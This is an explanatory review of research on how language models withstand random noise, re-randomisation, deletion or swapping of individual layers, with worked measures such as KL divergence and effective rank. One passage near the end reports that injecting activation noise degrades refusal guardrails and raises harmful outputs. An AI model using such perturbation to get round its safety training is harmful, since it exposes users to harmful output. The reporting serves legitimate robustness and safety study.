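# Robustness of language models to random perturbations of individual layers

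## Layers, noise and how a change in output is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The network has a few dozen layers that run in sequence. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what each layer computes. Each layer works on what the earlier layers produced, so an early error could in principle ruin everything after it, but often it does not. Researchers have added random noise to one layer of a trained model, or overwritten some of that layer's weights with random numbers, and found that the predictions hardly changed.

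Chip designers want to know how much error a network tolerates, because analog hardware uses little energy but computes inexactly. Engineers who compress models change nearly every weight a little and need the compressed model to behave as before. Interpretability researchers study what a network's internal vectors represent, and they use noise as a probe. If a small change to a vector in some direction changes the predictions, the model probably uses that direction.

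There are four competing explanations for the robustness. Feedforward layers may depend on only a few directions, so random noise mostly falls outside them. Models may actively suppress noise. Other layers may compensate for the damage. Finally, training may end in a wide, flat region of weights, where small changes barely affect the loss. Any test depends on which part of the model the experimenter disturbs, how strongly, and what counts as a change in the output.

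### The residual stream and the feedforward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part (also called the MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. If x is the vector that enters a layer, then in most models

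y = x + Attention(norm(x))

x_next = y + FF(norm(y))

where "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In its older form the feedforward layer is

FF(x) = W_out φ(W_in x).

The matrix W_in maps the input to a longer vector, φ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the function ReLU, for example, sets negative entries to zero), and W_out maps the result back. Llama, Qwen and most other current models use a gated variant with three matrices:

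FF(x) = W_down( φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Noise in x therefore enters the gated layer along two routes, whose results then multiply.

Because layers only add to the stream, x has a path around any single damaged layer. Noise added to the stream can still change as it moves through later layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note from Columbia University, explains that after someone adds a vector v to the stream, every later layer computes its output from the altered vector through a nonlinearity and a normalisation, and attention also spreads the change to other tokens. The total change at the end is v plus the changes in the later layers' outputs, which can cancel or amplify v.

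### Four ways to disturb a layer

Activation noise is a random vector added to a model's activations as it runs. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced the activation x at layer 6 of GPT-2 small with x + αd, where d is a unit vector and α is the distance moved. They did this at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text. Other experiments draw each coordinate of the noise separately from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which gives a vector of length about σ√D in D dimensions. Some also add noise in many places at once. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) adds it to the attention and feedforward outputs of every layer, so the results reflect accumulated damage and don't isolate the effect of any one layer.

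Weight noise is a random matrix E added to a stored weight matrix W. Since (W + E)x = Wx + Ex, it is equivalent to adding activation noise Ex at the matrix's output. If the entries of E are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in each output coordinate has standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) contains a related derivation for a simpler case, with one random number shared across a row of weights. Unlike activation noise drawn separately for each token, E stays the same from token to token, so identical inputs get identical errors. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) found that increasing either kind of noise in image classifiers eventually drives the output to a state that no longer depends on the input, but weight noise became numerically unstable on the way there.

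A harsher intervention discards trained weights altogether. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, distinguished two versions. Re-initialising returns a layer to the exact values it had before training, while re-randomising draws new values from the same starting distribution. The network is not retrained after either. In some networks the two have very different effects. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, trained 100 small classifiers of handwritten digits to about 97% accuracy. Re-initialising the third of six weight matrices lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while re-randomising it lowered accuracy by 87 points, to chance level. The two had similar effects in Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers published its starting weights. Re-initialising one of the two feedforward matrices in a layer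 lowered next-token accuracy from 47.7% to 33.3% on average, and re-randomising it lowered accuracy to 32.2%. A likely reason for the difference between the networks is that Pythia's residual stream carries the token's vector past the damaged matrix, whereas the digit classifier has no residual stream, so a random matrix scrambles everything that passes through it, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

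Ablation is the extreme case, which removes all of the layer's computation. The experimenter replaces the layer's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Using the average preserves any constant part of the output that later layers depend on, which zeroing would remove. Dropout is a partial ablation that sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected value unchanged.

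Noise and ablation overlap, because a perturbation can remove part of the original activation. Earlier work had pushed an activation towards another activation, which subtracts some of the original as it adds the new one. Lee and Heimersheim compared this with pushes along the difference between two unrelated activations, and the pushes that subtracted the original changed the output more. So part of the apparent sensitivity to a direction came from removing the original activation.

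### Setting the size of the noise

A natural measure of noise in weights is ‖E‖/‖W‖, the length of the noise matrix divided by the length of the original, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) adds Gaussian noise multiplied by the standard deviation of the matrix's entries and by a strength γ, so the noise has a relative size close to γ. Ablating a matrix by setting it to zero is a change of exactly 1. Replacing it with independent random values of the same spread is a larger change, about √2 ≈ 1.41, because the squared lengths of the old and new matrices add.

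In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) perturbed a 40-layer model that names pictures, one layer at a time, by multiplying weights by 1 plus Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0, so the error in each perturbed weight was typically as large as the weight itself or larger. They controlled the severity partly by varying the share of a layer's hidden units they perturbed, from 10% to 100%.

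Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, instead used absolute noise, at the same level for every weight in the model. One of their reference points is a standard deviation of 0.01. For comparison, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, list the variance of one gate matrix at layer 10 in several models. The corresponding standard deviation is about 0.014 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.18 in the much smaller SmolLM2-135M. Noise of 0.01 would be about 70% of the typical weight size in the Llama matrix and 6% in the SmolLM2 matrix.

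Even when two perturbations are measured in the same unit, the smaller one can do more harm. Aizpurua and colleagues reduced that gate matrix to 32 shared values and then altered them. In a compressed 3-billion-weight Llama, replacing them with fresh Gaussian values changed the matrix by 3.10 in relative terms and raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 12.3 to 21.0. Shuffling the existing values changed the matrix by only 1.99 but raised perplexity to 460.

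Activations grow with depth, which makes the effects of fixed-size noise hard to compare across layers. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the typical size of an activation entry in the open model OLMo-2 1B rose from about 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones. Noise with σ = 0.1 is therefore about three quarters of the signal in early layers and a tenth of it in late ones. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones by their activations. At the last checkpoint he examined, the late layers' probes withstood 7 times as much noise in raw units as the early layers' probes. After he rescaled each layer to the same size, the ratio was near 2. Measuring noise relative to the activations avoids most of this problem. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026), for example,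 uses noise of 0.5% to 20% of each channel's standard deviation.

Researchers must also choose whether the noise may lengthen the activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, held the length fixed by rotating the activation a towards a direction d through an angle α:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥,

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. Free addition does something slightly different. Random noise in hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the activation, so noise of length r turns the vector by the angle whose tangent is r/‖a‖ and also lengthens it. If the noise is as long as the activation, the vector turns by 45 degrees and grows by 41%. The next layer normalises its input and so receives roughly what a plain rotation would have given it. But the longer vector stays in the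 stream, where the outputs of later layers count for less against it.

Noise sizes from different papers can sometimes be roughly compared. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses Gaussian noise with σ = 1 at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and this noise has a length of about √768, or 28. Lee and Heimersheim measured a mean distance of 81.6 between two real activations at that layer, so the noise is about a third as long as that distance. The estimate assumes that both papers used similar text and the same point within the layer. Such a comparison is usually not possible between different models, or between noise at one token and noise at all tokens.

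### Measuring the change in output

The KL divergence compares the original next-token probabilities p with the perturbed ones q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and perturbed output distributions is zero when the two agree exactly, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and noise moves them to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the three terms of the divergence are 0.108, −0.045 and −0.041, which sum to about 0.023 nats. The top token stays the same, so top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first, would show no change.

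Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text; perplexity is e raised to the loss. In the example, the loss rises by 0.154 if the first token was correct, but falls by 0.223 if it was the second and by 0.405 if it was the third. The average of these changes, weighted by the original probabilities, is again 0.023. KL divergence is therefore the expected rise in loss on text sampled from the original model. On real text, increases in loss at some positions can offset decreases at others, so the average loss may barely change even when the model's probabilities change considerably.

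Accuracy and KL divergence can rank damage differently. When Mason-Williams and colleagues re-initialised the second matrix of their digit classifier, accuracy fell by 6.3 points and the KL divergence was 0.27. Re-initialising the fifth matrix lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points but changed the classifier's confidence more, giving a KL divergence of 0.36.

Some experiments compare the original and perturbed residual streams at a late layer instead of comparing outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed layer 2 and measured the straight-line distance at the second-to-last layer, which leaves many layers in which the model can respond. This measure detects changes that barely show in the final probabilities. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the output distribution was more robust than the final activations, and that the KL divergence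 rose sharply only once noise had replaced more than 40% of the original activation.

Task accuracy is the coarsest measure because each answer is scored as either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found that as weight noise increased, scores stayed flat and then collapsed on benchmarks where the model writes out an answer, but changed smoothly on benchmarks that compare likelihoods. Within the flat range, the model's sentences often changed while its final answers stayed correct. The scoring can therefore explain much of why the change looks so abrupt, although Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds are not the only cause.

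### Singular values, effective rank and the Jacobian

A matrix acts on a vector by splitting it along a set of perpendicular input directions, multiplying each component by a factor, and reassembling the result along perpendicular output directions. The factors s_1, s_2, … are its singular values. The rank counts how many of them are not zero, which makes it a poor guide to how many matter. Effective rank weighs them. With p_i = s_i² / Σ s_j², it is

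effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i ),

the exponential of the entropy of the normalised squares. A matrix with k equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of k. Take singular values of 10, 1 and 1. Their squares are 100, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.980, 0.0098 and 0.0098, the entropy is 0.110, and the effective rank is about 1.1, although the matrix has rank 3. A push along the first input direction moves the output ten times as far as an equal push along either of the others.

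Definitions vary here too. Some papers skip the squaring, which gives 1.8 for the same matrix. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, gives 1.02. A more serious limitation is that all these figures can be computed from the weights alone, without accounting for the inputs the layer receives. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested stable rank and several similar measures, and none distinguished layers that survive replacement from layers that do not.

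The Jacobian brings the input back in. It is the matrix J of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input, so that for a very small disturbance δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

For the older feedforward layer, the Jacobian is J = W_out diag(φ′(W_in x)) W_in, where the diagonal matrix holds the slopes of the nonlinearity. The slopes depend on x, so J and its effective rank differ from token to token even though the weights do not. In the gated layer the Jacobian has two terms because x enters by two routes. Noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate of x changes the output by a vector whose mean squared length is σ² Σ s_i², where the s_i are here the singular values of J.

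The same reasoning applies to everything between the disturbed layer and the output. Small noise shifts the final scores in proportion to σ, and KL divergence grows with σ² because its minimum is at zero shift. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, the median KL divergence in GPT-2 small was 0.004 nats at σ = 0.1 and 0.099 at σ = 0.5, close to the 25-fold rise that the square law predicts. It was 0.54 at σ = 1 and 1.98 at σ = 2, but only 3.78 at σ = 5, where the law would have given more than 12. The Jacobian describes the curve only at small σ and cannot be used to predict where the growth slows.

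### The noise sweep

To compare layers, an experimenter needs one number for each. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, obtained it by injecting Gaussian noise after a single layer, raising σ until accuracy collapsed, and then moving on to the next layer. To each layer's results they fitted an S-shaped curve,

accuracy(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s)),

where a_max is the accuracy without noise, a_min is usually the level of guessing, and s sets how gradual the fall is. The midpoint μ is the layer's tolerance. For a ten-way classifier with 70% clean accuracy, it is the noise level at which accuracy has dropped to 40%.

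Their networks were small image and speech classifiers, many of them trained with noise. Such training raises tolerance, partly because the weights grow until the signal is much larger than the noise. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, adds that this protection works only when the noise in use resembles the noise in training. Tolerances measured in such networks are no guide to the tolerance of a language model trained without that noise.

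The midpoint is also meaningful only if accuracy falls in a single clean drop. Borras and colleagues found that, in a network with a normalisation step, multiplying the activations of some layers by noise lowered accuracy by less than 10 points even at σ = 10¹⁰, so those layers had no midpoint. Without the normalisation, accuracy dropped, levelled off and dropped again, a pattern that a single S-curve fits badly.

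Simpler sweeps replace the fitted curve with a fixed threshold. Reblitz-Richardson recorded the first noise level, from the list 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, at which a probe's accuracy fell below 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe that was already below 0.6 without noise scored 0.1, and one that never fell below it scored 10, whatever its true limit. When he extended the list to 100, the average for late layers reached 44 at one stage of training. The coarse steps also distort results, because a layer that fails at 1.1 gets the same score as one that fails at 2.9. In a comparison of three fine-tuned models, rescaling the activations while keeping the coarse list reversed the order of the models. A direct calculation without a list or a cap showed that the reversal was an artefact.

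A threshold on the output can fail in the same way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first used a single threshold for all directions, but the most sensitive direction changed the output about 70 times as much as the least sensitive, measured by KL divergence. Some directions never reached the threshold and others passed it almost immediately. They then gave each pair of directions its own threshold, set at half of the smaller of the two peak responses. This guarantees a crossing, but the angle at which it occurs is relative to that pair.

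## What perturbing one layer does to a model's output

Researchers first perturbed networks one layer at a time in image classifiers. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer took trained networks, with and without residual connections, and reset a single layer to its initial values or to new random ones. They called a layer "robust" if resetting it to its initial values barely lowered accuracy, and "critical" if doing so dropped accuracy to chance. In many cases, training had hardly changed the robust layers' weights. In small fully connected networks, the critical layer was the first one. They concluded that the number of parameters and their overall size are too coarse for studying how a network generalises, because layers of equal size can matter to very different degrees.

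The layers of language models differ just as much in their sensitivity to perturbation. Few developers publish a model's starting weights, so researchers have mostly deleted layers, reordered them or added noise to them instead of resetting them to those weights.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32 layers and up to 6.9 billion weights. They used a million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They deleted each layer in turn, so that the residual stream skipped it unchanged, and separately swapped each layer with the next one, without retraining the model. They compared the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's by KL divergence and top-1 agreement. They also ran three benchmarks, which test choosing a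 sentence's ending, answering easy science questions and guessing the last word of a passage.

When one layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbour, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 predictions. That range cannot include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it severely damaged the predictions of every model, regardless of size or family. The damaged models spread their probability thinly across the vocabulary instead of repeating one token. Deleting a middle layer or swapping it with a neighbour had little effect, but the damage rose again near the end of the model. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful as losing the first, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

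Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, as earlier researchers had found in transformers that classify images. The arithmetic of the residual stream suggests why. Let x be the stream, f the layer in question and g the next one. The stream after both layers is then

original: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

f deleted: x + g(x).

If the layers' outputs are small compared with the residual stream, g(x + f(x)) is close to g(x) + J_g f(x), where J_g is the Jacobian of g. Swapping the layers then changes the result by about J_f g(x) − J_g f(x), which is small whenever neither layer's output depends much on what the other has just added. Deleting f removes both f(x) and its effect on g. The tolerance for swaps is therefore evidence that neighbouring middle layers depend only weakly on each other. Lad and colleagues similarly interpret it as a sign that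 some of the model's operations can run in either order, though they say this needs more experiments.

Deleting a layer changes the residual stream by exactly the vector the layer would have written, so the change lies along directions the model uses. A random vector of the same length would mostly point elsewhere. A model can tolerate isotropic noise because later layers are insensitive to most directions, but that alone would not explain why it tolerates a deletion. Lad and colleagues attribute this tolerance partly to residual connections, which let several routes contribute to the same prediction, and mention that later layers may compensate for the missing output.

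### Four proposed stages

Because the damage depended strongly on depth, Lad and colleagues looked for an explanation in what layers do at each depth. They also tested models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families and proposed that a transformer processes its input in four stages.

They named the first stage detokenization. Tokens are often fragments of words, which the early layers join into whole words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, and becomes less local with depth. To find a specific mechanism, the team compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens made up a single word with inputs that had no such word. One attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B behaved differently on the two sets, and on the real words its attention from the final token went most strongly to the word's first token. They also treat the first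 layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. Without the first layer, every later layer receives input unlike any it received in training.

The second stage, feature engineering, builds up information about meaning without yet turning it into a prediction. The team trained probes to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined, but even the best accuracies were only a little above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the stream partway through, as if the model had to predict at that point. These predictions stayed vague through the early and middle layers.

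From about the midpoint, those intermediate predictions narrow and approach the final one. The team called this third stage prediction ensembling and linked it to individual neurons in the feedforward layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w_out to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying w_out by the output matrix W_U gives the neuron's effect on each token's score. For most neurons these effects are small and spread out. A prediction neuron has a few very large positive effects, so it promotes a small set of tokens, while a suppression neuron has a few large negative ones. Across 16 models, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and became more common with depth, but suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end.

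In the last stage, residual sharpening, the final layers remove leftover features and settle how confident the prediction is. The team tested this by running each layer in a block of five consecutive layers twice in a row. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the final prediction more concentrated, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth raised benchmark scores. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls this stage residual calibration instead. The new name fits a separate finding in *Calibration Across Layers* (2025), which followed several open models through MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the upper layers, the models adjusted their confidence after they had already become certain of an answer. The paper also found that shifting the residual stream along a particular direction made the models' confidence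 match their accuracy better without changing the accuracy.

The four stages describe the depth pattern well, but the deletion data support some of them more than others. Deletions clearly show that the first layer is important. Alone, they can't distinguish feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because both fall largely in the middle layers, which tolerate deletion. The evidence for a boundary between these two stages comes from the probes, the logit lens and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues also compared the layers' activations and found blocks of adjacent layers with nearly the same geometry. Some similarity between adjacent layers is expected, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it unchanged. Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap, that their boundaries are approximate and that individual tokens may take different paths.

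### Noise and random values in one layer's weights

Unlike deleting a layer, adding noise to weights can be done in any amount, and it can keep some properties of a matrix while scrambling others. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) used this in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* to test which properties matter. They took DistilBERT, a six-layer language model of about 65 million weights that reads a whole sentence at once, in a version further trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They altered six parts of it, one at a time: the table that encodes each token's position, two weight matrices in the first layer, two in the last, and the output layer that assigns the labels. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines how many of the names the model finds with how many of its labels are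 right.

Replacing every weight in the first layer with its sign, +1 or −1, severely damaged performance, and also removing the smallest weights soon left the model doing little better than chance. With the same changes to the last layer, the model kept a high F1 score even after most of the weights were removed. Uniform random noise and sign flips gave broadly the same ranking of early and late layers.

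Two other alterations shuffled the weights. Scheme A kept only the proportion of positive weights in the matrix, while scheme B kept every weight's sign in place and shuffled only the magnitudes. Applying scheme B to the later layers had almost no effect on the F1 score. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, the cosine similarity between the original matrix and its scheme B version is E[|w|]² / E[w²] = 2/π, or about 0.64. The relative error ‖E‖/‖W‖ is then √(2 − 2 × 0.64), about 0.85, against 1.41 for independent random values, so scheme B preserves much of the original matrix. Replacing weights by ±1 also keeps their signs, but it greatly increases the matrix's norm, since trained weights are usually much smaller than 1. That may be part of why binarising the early layers hurt more than shuffling them did.

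The same team had tried these schemes on small image classifiers with one hidden layer and no residual connections. Accuracy there fell to chance under scheme A, and also under a scheme that kept the number of positive and negative weights at each unit but changed which weights were positive. DistilBERT still performed reasonably well under scheme A. Jankowski and colleagues attribute this to residual connections, which would also explain why Pythia withstood re-randomising better than the digit classifier did.

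The image experiments also showed that a network's tolerance depends on the task it learned. The team trained identical small classifiers to tell pairs of digits apart. When they replaced the weights with their signs, a classifier for 0 and 3 lost almost no accuracy, while one for 1 and 7 fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing. Classifiers for easy pairs also withstood more additive noise in their weights. Across all the pairs, the loss from binarising and the loss from scheme B had a rank correlation of 0.96.

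DistilBERT tolerated changes to its last layer, while the models in the deletion experiments were sensitive to changes in theirs, but the two studies measured different things. Jankowski and colleagues altered one matrix and scored whether the model chose the right label from a short list. Lad and colleagues removed or moved an entire layer and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Perturbing a late layer can shift those probabilities considerably without changing which of a few labels scores highest. DistilBERT also has only six layers, and it learned to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one.

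Yang and colleagues perturbed a much larger model, LLaVA 1.6, whose language part has 13 billion weights. They had it name pictures from a clinical test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They tested every layer with each combination of ten noise strengths, ten shares of affected units and 50 random draws, for about 37 million attempts. The mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by about 5–10 percentage points. The harshest left 10–25% correct, and most of the failures were invented words or no answer.

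Between those extremes, the output probabilities flattened smoothly as the noise grew. The choice of random draw made little difference. For each of the 50 draws, the team ranked the pictures by how often the model named them correctly and compared the ranking with that of 88 patients. The rank correlations all fell between 0.488 and 0.508. Each correlation averages over the 4,000 combinations of layer, strength and share, which removes much of the variation between draws, so this stability is weaker evidence about any single noisy run.

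### Noise in the outputs of every layer

Some of the clearest numbers on activation noise come from a harsher test that perturbs every layer at once. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, researchers at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to only the tokens of one sentence in the prompt. They asked easy questions about the text, such as which of two sentences was about animals, and looked for the strongest perturbation at which a model still answered at least 95% correctly.

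Dropout is easier to compare between models than Gaussian noise, because its size is relative to the activations. At dropout rate p, the expected squared error in an entry a is a² p/(1 − p), so the error vector is about √(p/(1 − p)) times as long as the output it disturbs. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the error is about as long as the output. The table lists the highest dropout rate each model tolerated, the corresponding relative error, and the highest tolerated standard deviation of Gaussian noise.

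| Model | Dropout rate tolerated | Error relative to output | Gaussian σ tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.66 | 1.39 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.014 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.86 | 2.48 | 0.27 |

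With dropout, all eight models still answered correctly when the error in every output at that sentence had a norm about equal to the output's or larger. The tolerated dropout rates are fairly similar across models, but the tolerated σ varies about 67-fold between Mistral Small and Seed-OSS. Most of that variation probably reflects differences in the size of the models' activations. Such differences also make fixed-size noise hard to compare across layers.

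These results show that, for simple comprehension, a model can absorb a large random error in every part of every layer. Explanations that rely on one or a few tolerant layers also have to account for this case. The results do not show that noise as large as the signal is harmless, because the questions were very easy and the rest of the prompt was clean. The errors in different layers were also independent, so they partly cancel in the residual stream, while the layers' useful outputs can add up.

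### Weights and layers that a model cannot lose

Random noise perturbs a whole matrix at once, so an experimenter can miss a single weight that the model depends on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Setting one particular weight to zero in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama raised perplexity by about three orders of magnitude and reduced the model to guessing on multiple-choice tests. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. The weight is in the output matrix of an early feedforward layer, and it produces one enormous activation that later layers depend on.

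Noise experiments will usually miss a super weight, a single weight that the model cannot do without, because random noise rarely comes close to zeroing it. Multiplicative noise with σ = 0.1 leaves a weight within 10% of its value about two times in three. Additive noise on the scale of a typical weight changes an exceptionally large one by an even smaller fraction. A layer that withstands moderate weight noise may therefore still contain a super weight.

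Newer models are also fragile in their early layers. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen could no longer write coherent text without layer 1, and Llama failed in the same way when either of its first two layers was removed. In both models, removing only the feedforward part of one early layer caused complete failure, while removing the attention part did less damage. Nepal and colleagues connect this with super weights, but their experiment cannot show whether a single weight was responsible, because it zeroed the whole feedforward part, which has about 176 million weights in a Llama 3.1 8B layer.

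Their main result concerns the model's middle and later layers, which Lad and colleagues had found tolerant. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition-style problems), and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Removing certain layers lowered accuracy on maths by 60–80% from the baseline. The largest drops came from removing layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. On TriviaQA, the largest loss from removing any layer was 10–30%, and no layer stood out.

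The models kept their command of language. Two answers to the same word problem followed a sensible plan but contained wrong arithmetic. The problem was to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the answer is 5. With layer 23 removed, Qwen correctly worked out 0.4 pages a minute and set up the division 120/0.4, but gave 2,400 instead of 300, and then converted 2,400 minutes to 30 hours. Llama without layer 15 simplified 20/8 to 4 and later 480/60 to 96.

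Some of the gap between maths and trivia may come from the length of the answers. If a damaged model makes a mistake in 5% of its steps, it gets a one-step question right 95% of the time but a ten-step problem only about 60% of the time. But this effect would increase the harm from damaging any layer, so it would not by itself explain why layer 23 stood out in one model and layers 15 and 18 in another. The same layers stood out at all five levels of difficulty in the MATH problems. Some specialisation therefore seems likely, though the experiment covers only two families of models of about the same size.

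The critical layers were in place before the models had any training in following instructions or reasoning. Nepal and colleagues compared each base model with three descendants: one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The descendants broadly depended on the same layers as their base model. The team also removed the attention and feedforward parts of a layer separately. Both parts contributed to the loss in Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, but the feedforward part accounted for nearly all of it in Llama's layer 18.

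Nepal and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why the critical layers matter. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their activations after each layer. On the maths prompt, the groupings changed most between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, where the critical layers lie. On the trivia prompt, they barely changed. This is a correlation from one prompt per task, and Nepal and colleagues call it exploratory.

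Nepal and colleagues cite two similar exceptions. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi found "cornerstone" layers, and removing any one of them makes a model's performance collapse. Sun and colleagues could remove or reorder layers for some tasks but not for multi-step reasoning. An explanation of robustness therefore has to allow for layers that matter little for most predictions but a great deal for a few kinds of task.

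### Changes that average scores miss

Even at 95% top-1 agreement, an altered model's text can soon differ from the original's, because the model makes a prediction at every token. If each prediction has an independent 5% chance of changing, the first difference appears after about 20 tokens on average. At 72% agreement, it appears after about four. The new text may be just as good, which is one reason benchmark scores can stay level.

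Errors can also change in kind as they become more frequent. In the picture-naming experiment, Yang and colleagues found that light noise mostly produced related words, such as "dog" for "cat". Heavier noise produced unrelated words, then invented ones. An accuracy figure would count all of these as wrong answers. The rank correlation between how difficult pictures were for LLaVA and for patients was only 0.134 without noise, but rose to about 0.5 under moderate to strong noise.

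Behaviour that developers add late in training, such as refusing harmful requests, may be especially vulnerable to perturbation. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of every layer at once and gave models requests that they would normally refuse. The noise raised the rate of harmful outputs, as judged by an automatic classifier, by up to 27%. Qwen 2.5 was an exception, going from coherent refusals to empty or nonsensical outputs. Because the noise was added to every layer, the experiment does not show which layers refusals depend on.

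They suspected that such training makes shallow changes that noise easily disrupts. They tested a related idea on harmless material by training copies of a small model, Gemma 2B, on school maths problems for different lengths of time and on different numbers of examples. The copies with more training scored better before noise was added, but under heavy noise all the copies scored about the same, so the extra training had not made them more tolerant of noise.

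The same researchers also gave a reasoning model 15 competition maths problems, five times at each noise level. Without noise it solved 4, made an arithmetic error on 1 and left 10 unfinished. At one light noise level it solved about as many, 4.2 on average, but arithmetic errors rose to 2.4 and unfinished answers fell to 8.4, apparently because the noise broke some of the loops in which the model kept rechecking itself. At the two highest levels it solved only about one. With 15 problems the small differences are uncertain, but the pattern resembles the one in the layer-removal experiments, where the reasoning kept its structure and the arithmetic failed.

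*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, a LawZero study, adds evidence that noise can have a detectable effect on a model even when it does not affect ordinary answers. The researchers showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one, and asked which one it was. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models chose correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most were always correct. For every model, there was a range of strengths at which the disturbance influenced this choice while accuracy on simple comprehension questions stayed at 95% or better. In Qwen 3.8 27B, the influence began just above a dropout rate of 0.012, which corresponds to an error vector only about a tenth as long as the activation vector.

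Several controls make trivial explanations less likely. The models did not choose the disturbed sentence when asked which sentence was about animals, which suggests they were not simply drawn to it. For most models, lower probability alone did not explain the choice of the disturbed sentence. Models detected the disturbance slightly better when only the first third of the layers was disturbed than when all of them were, so its trace survives the remaining two thirds. Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish intermediate versions, was already above chance at the end of pretraining.

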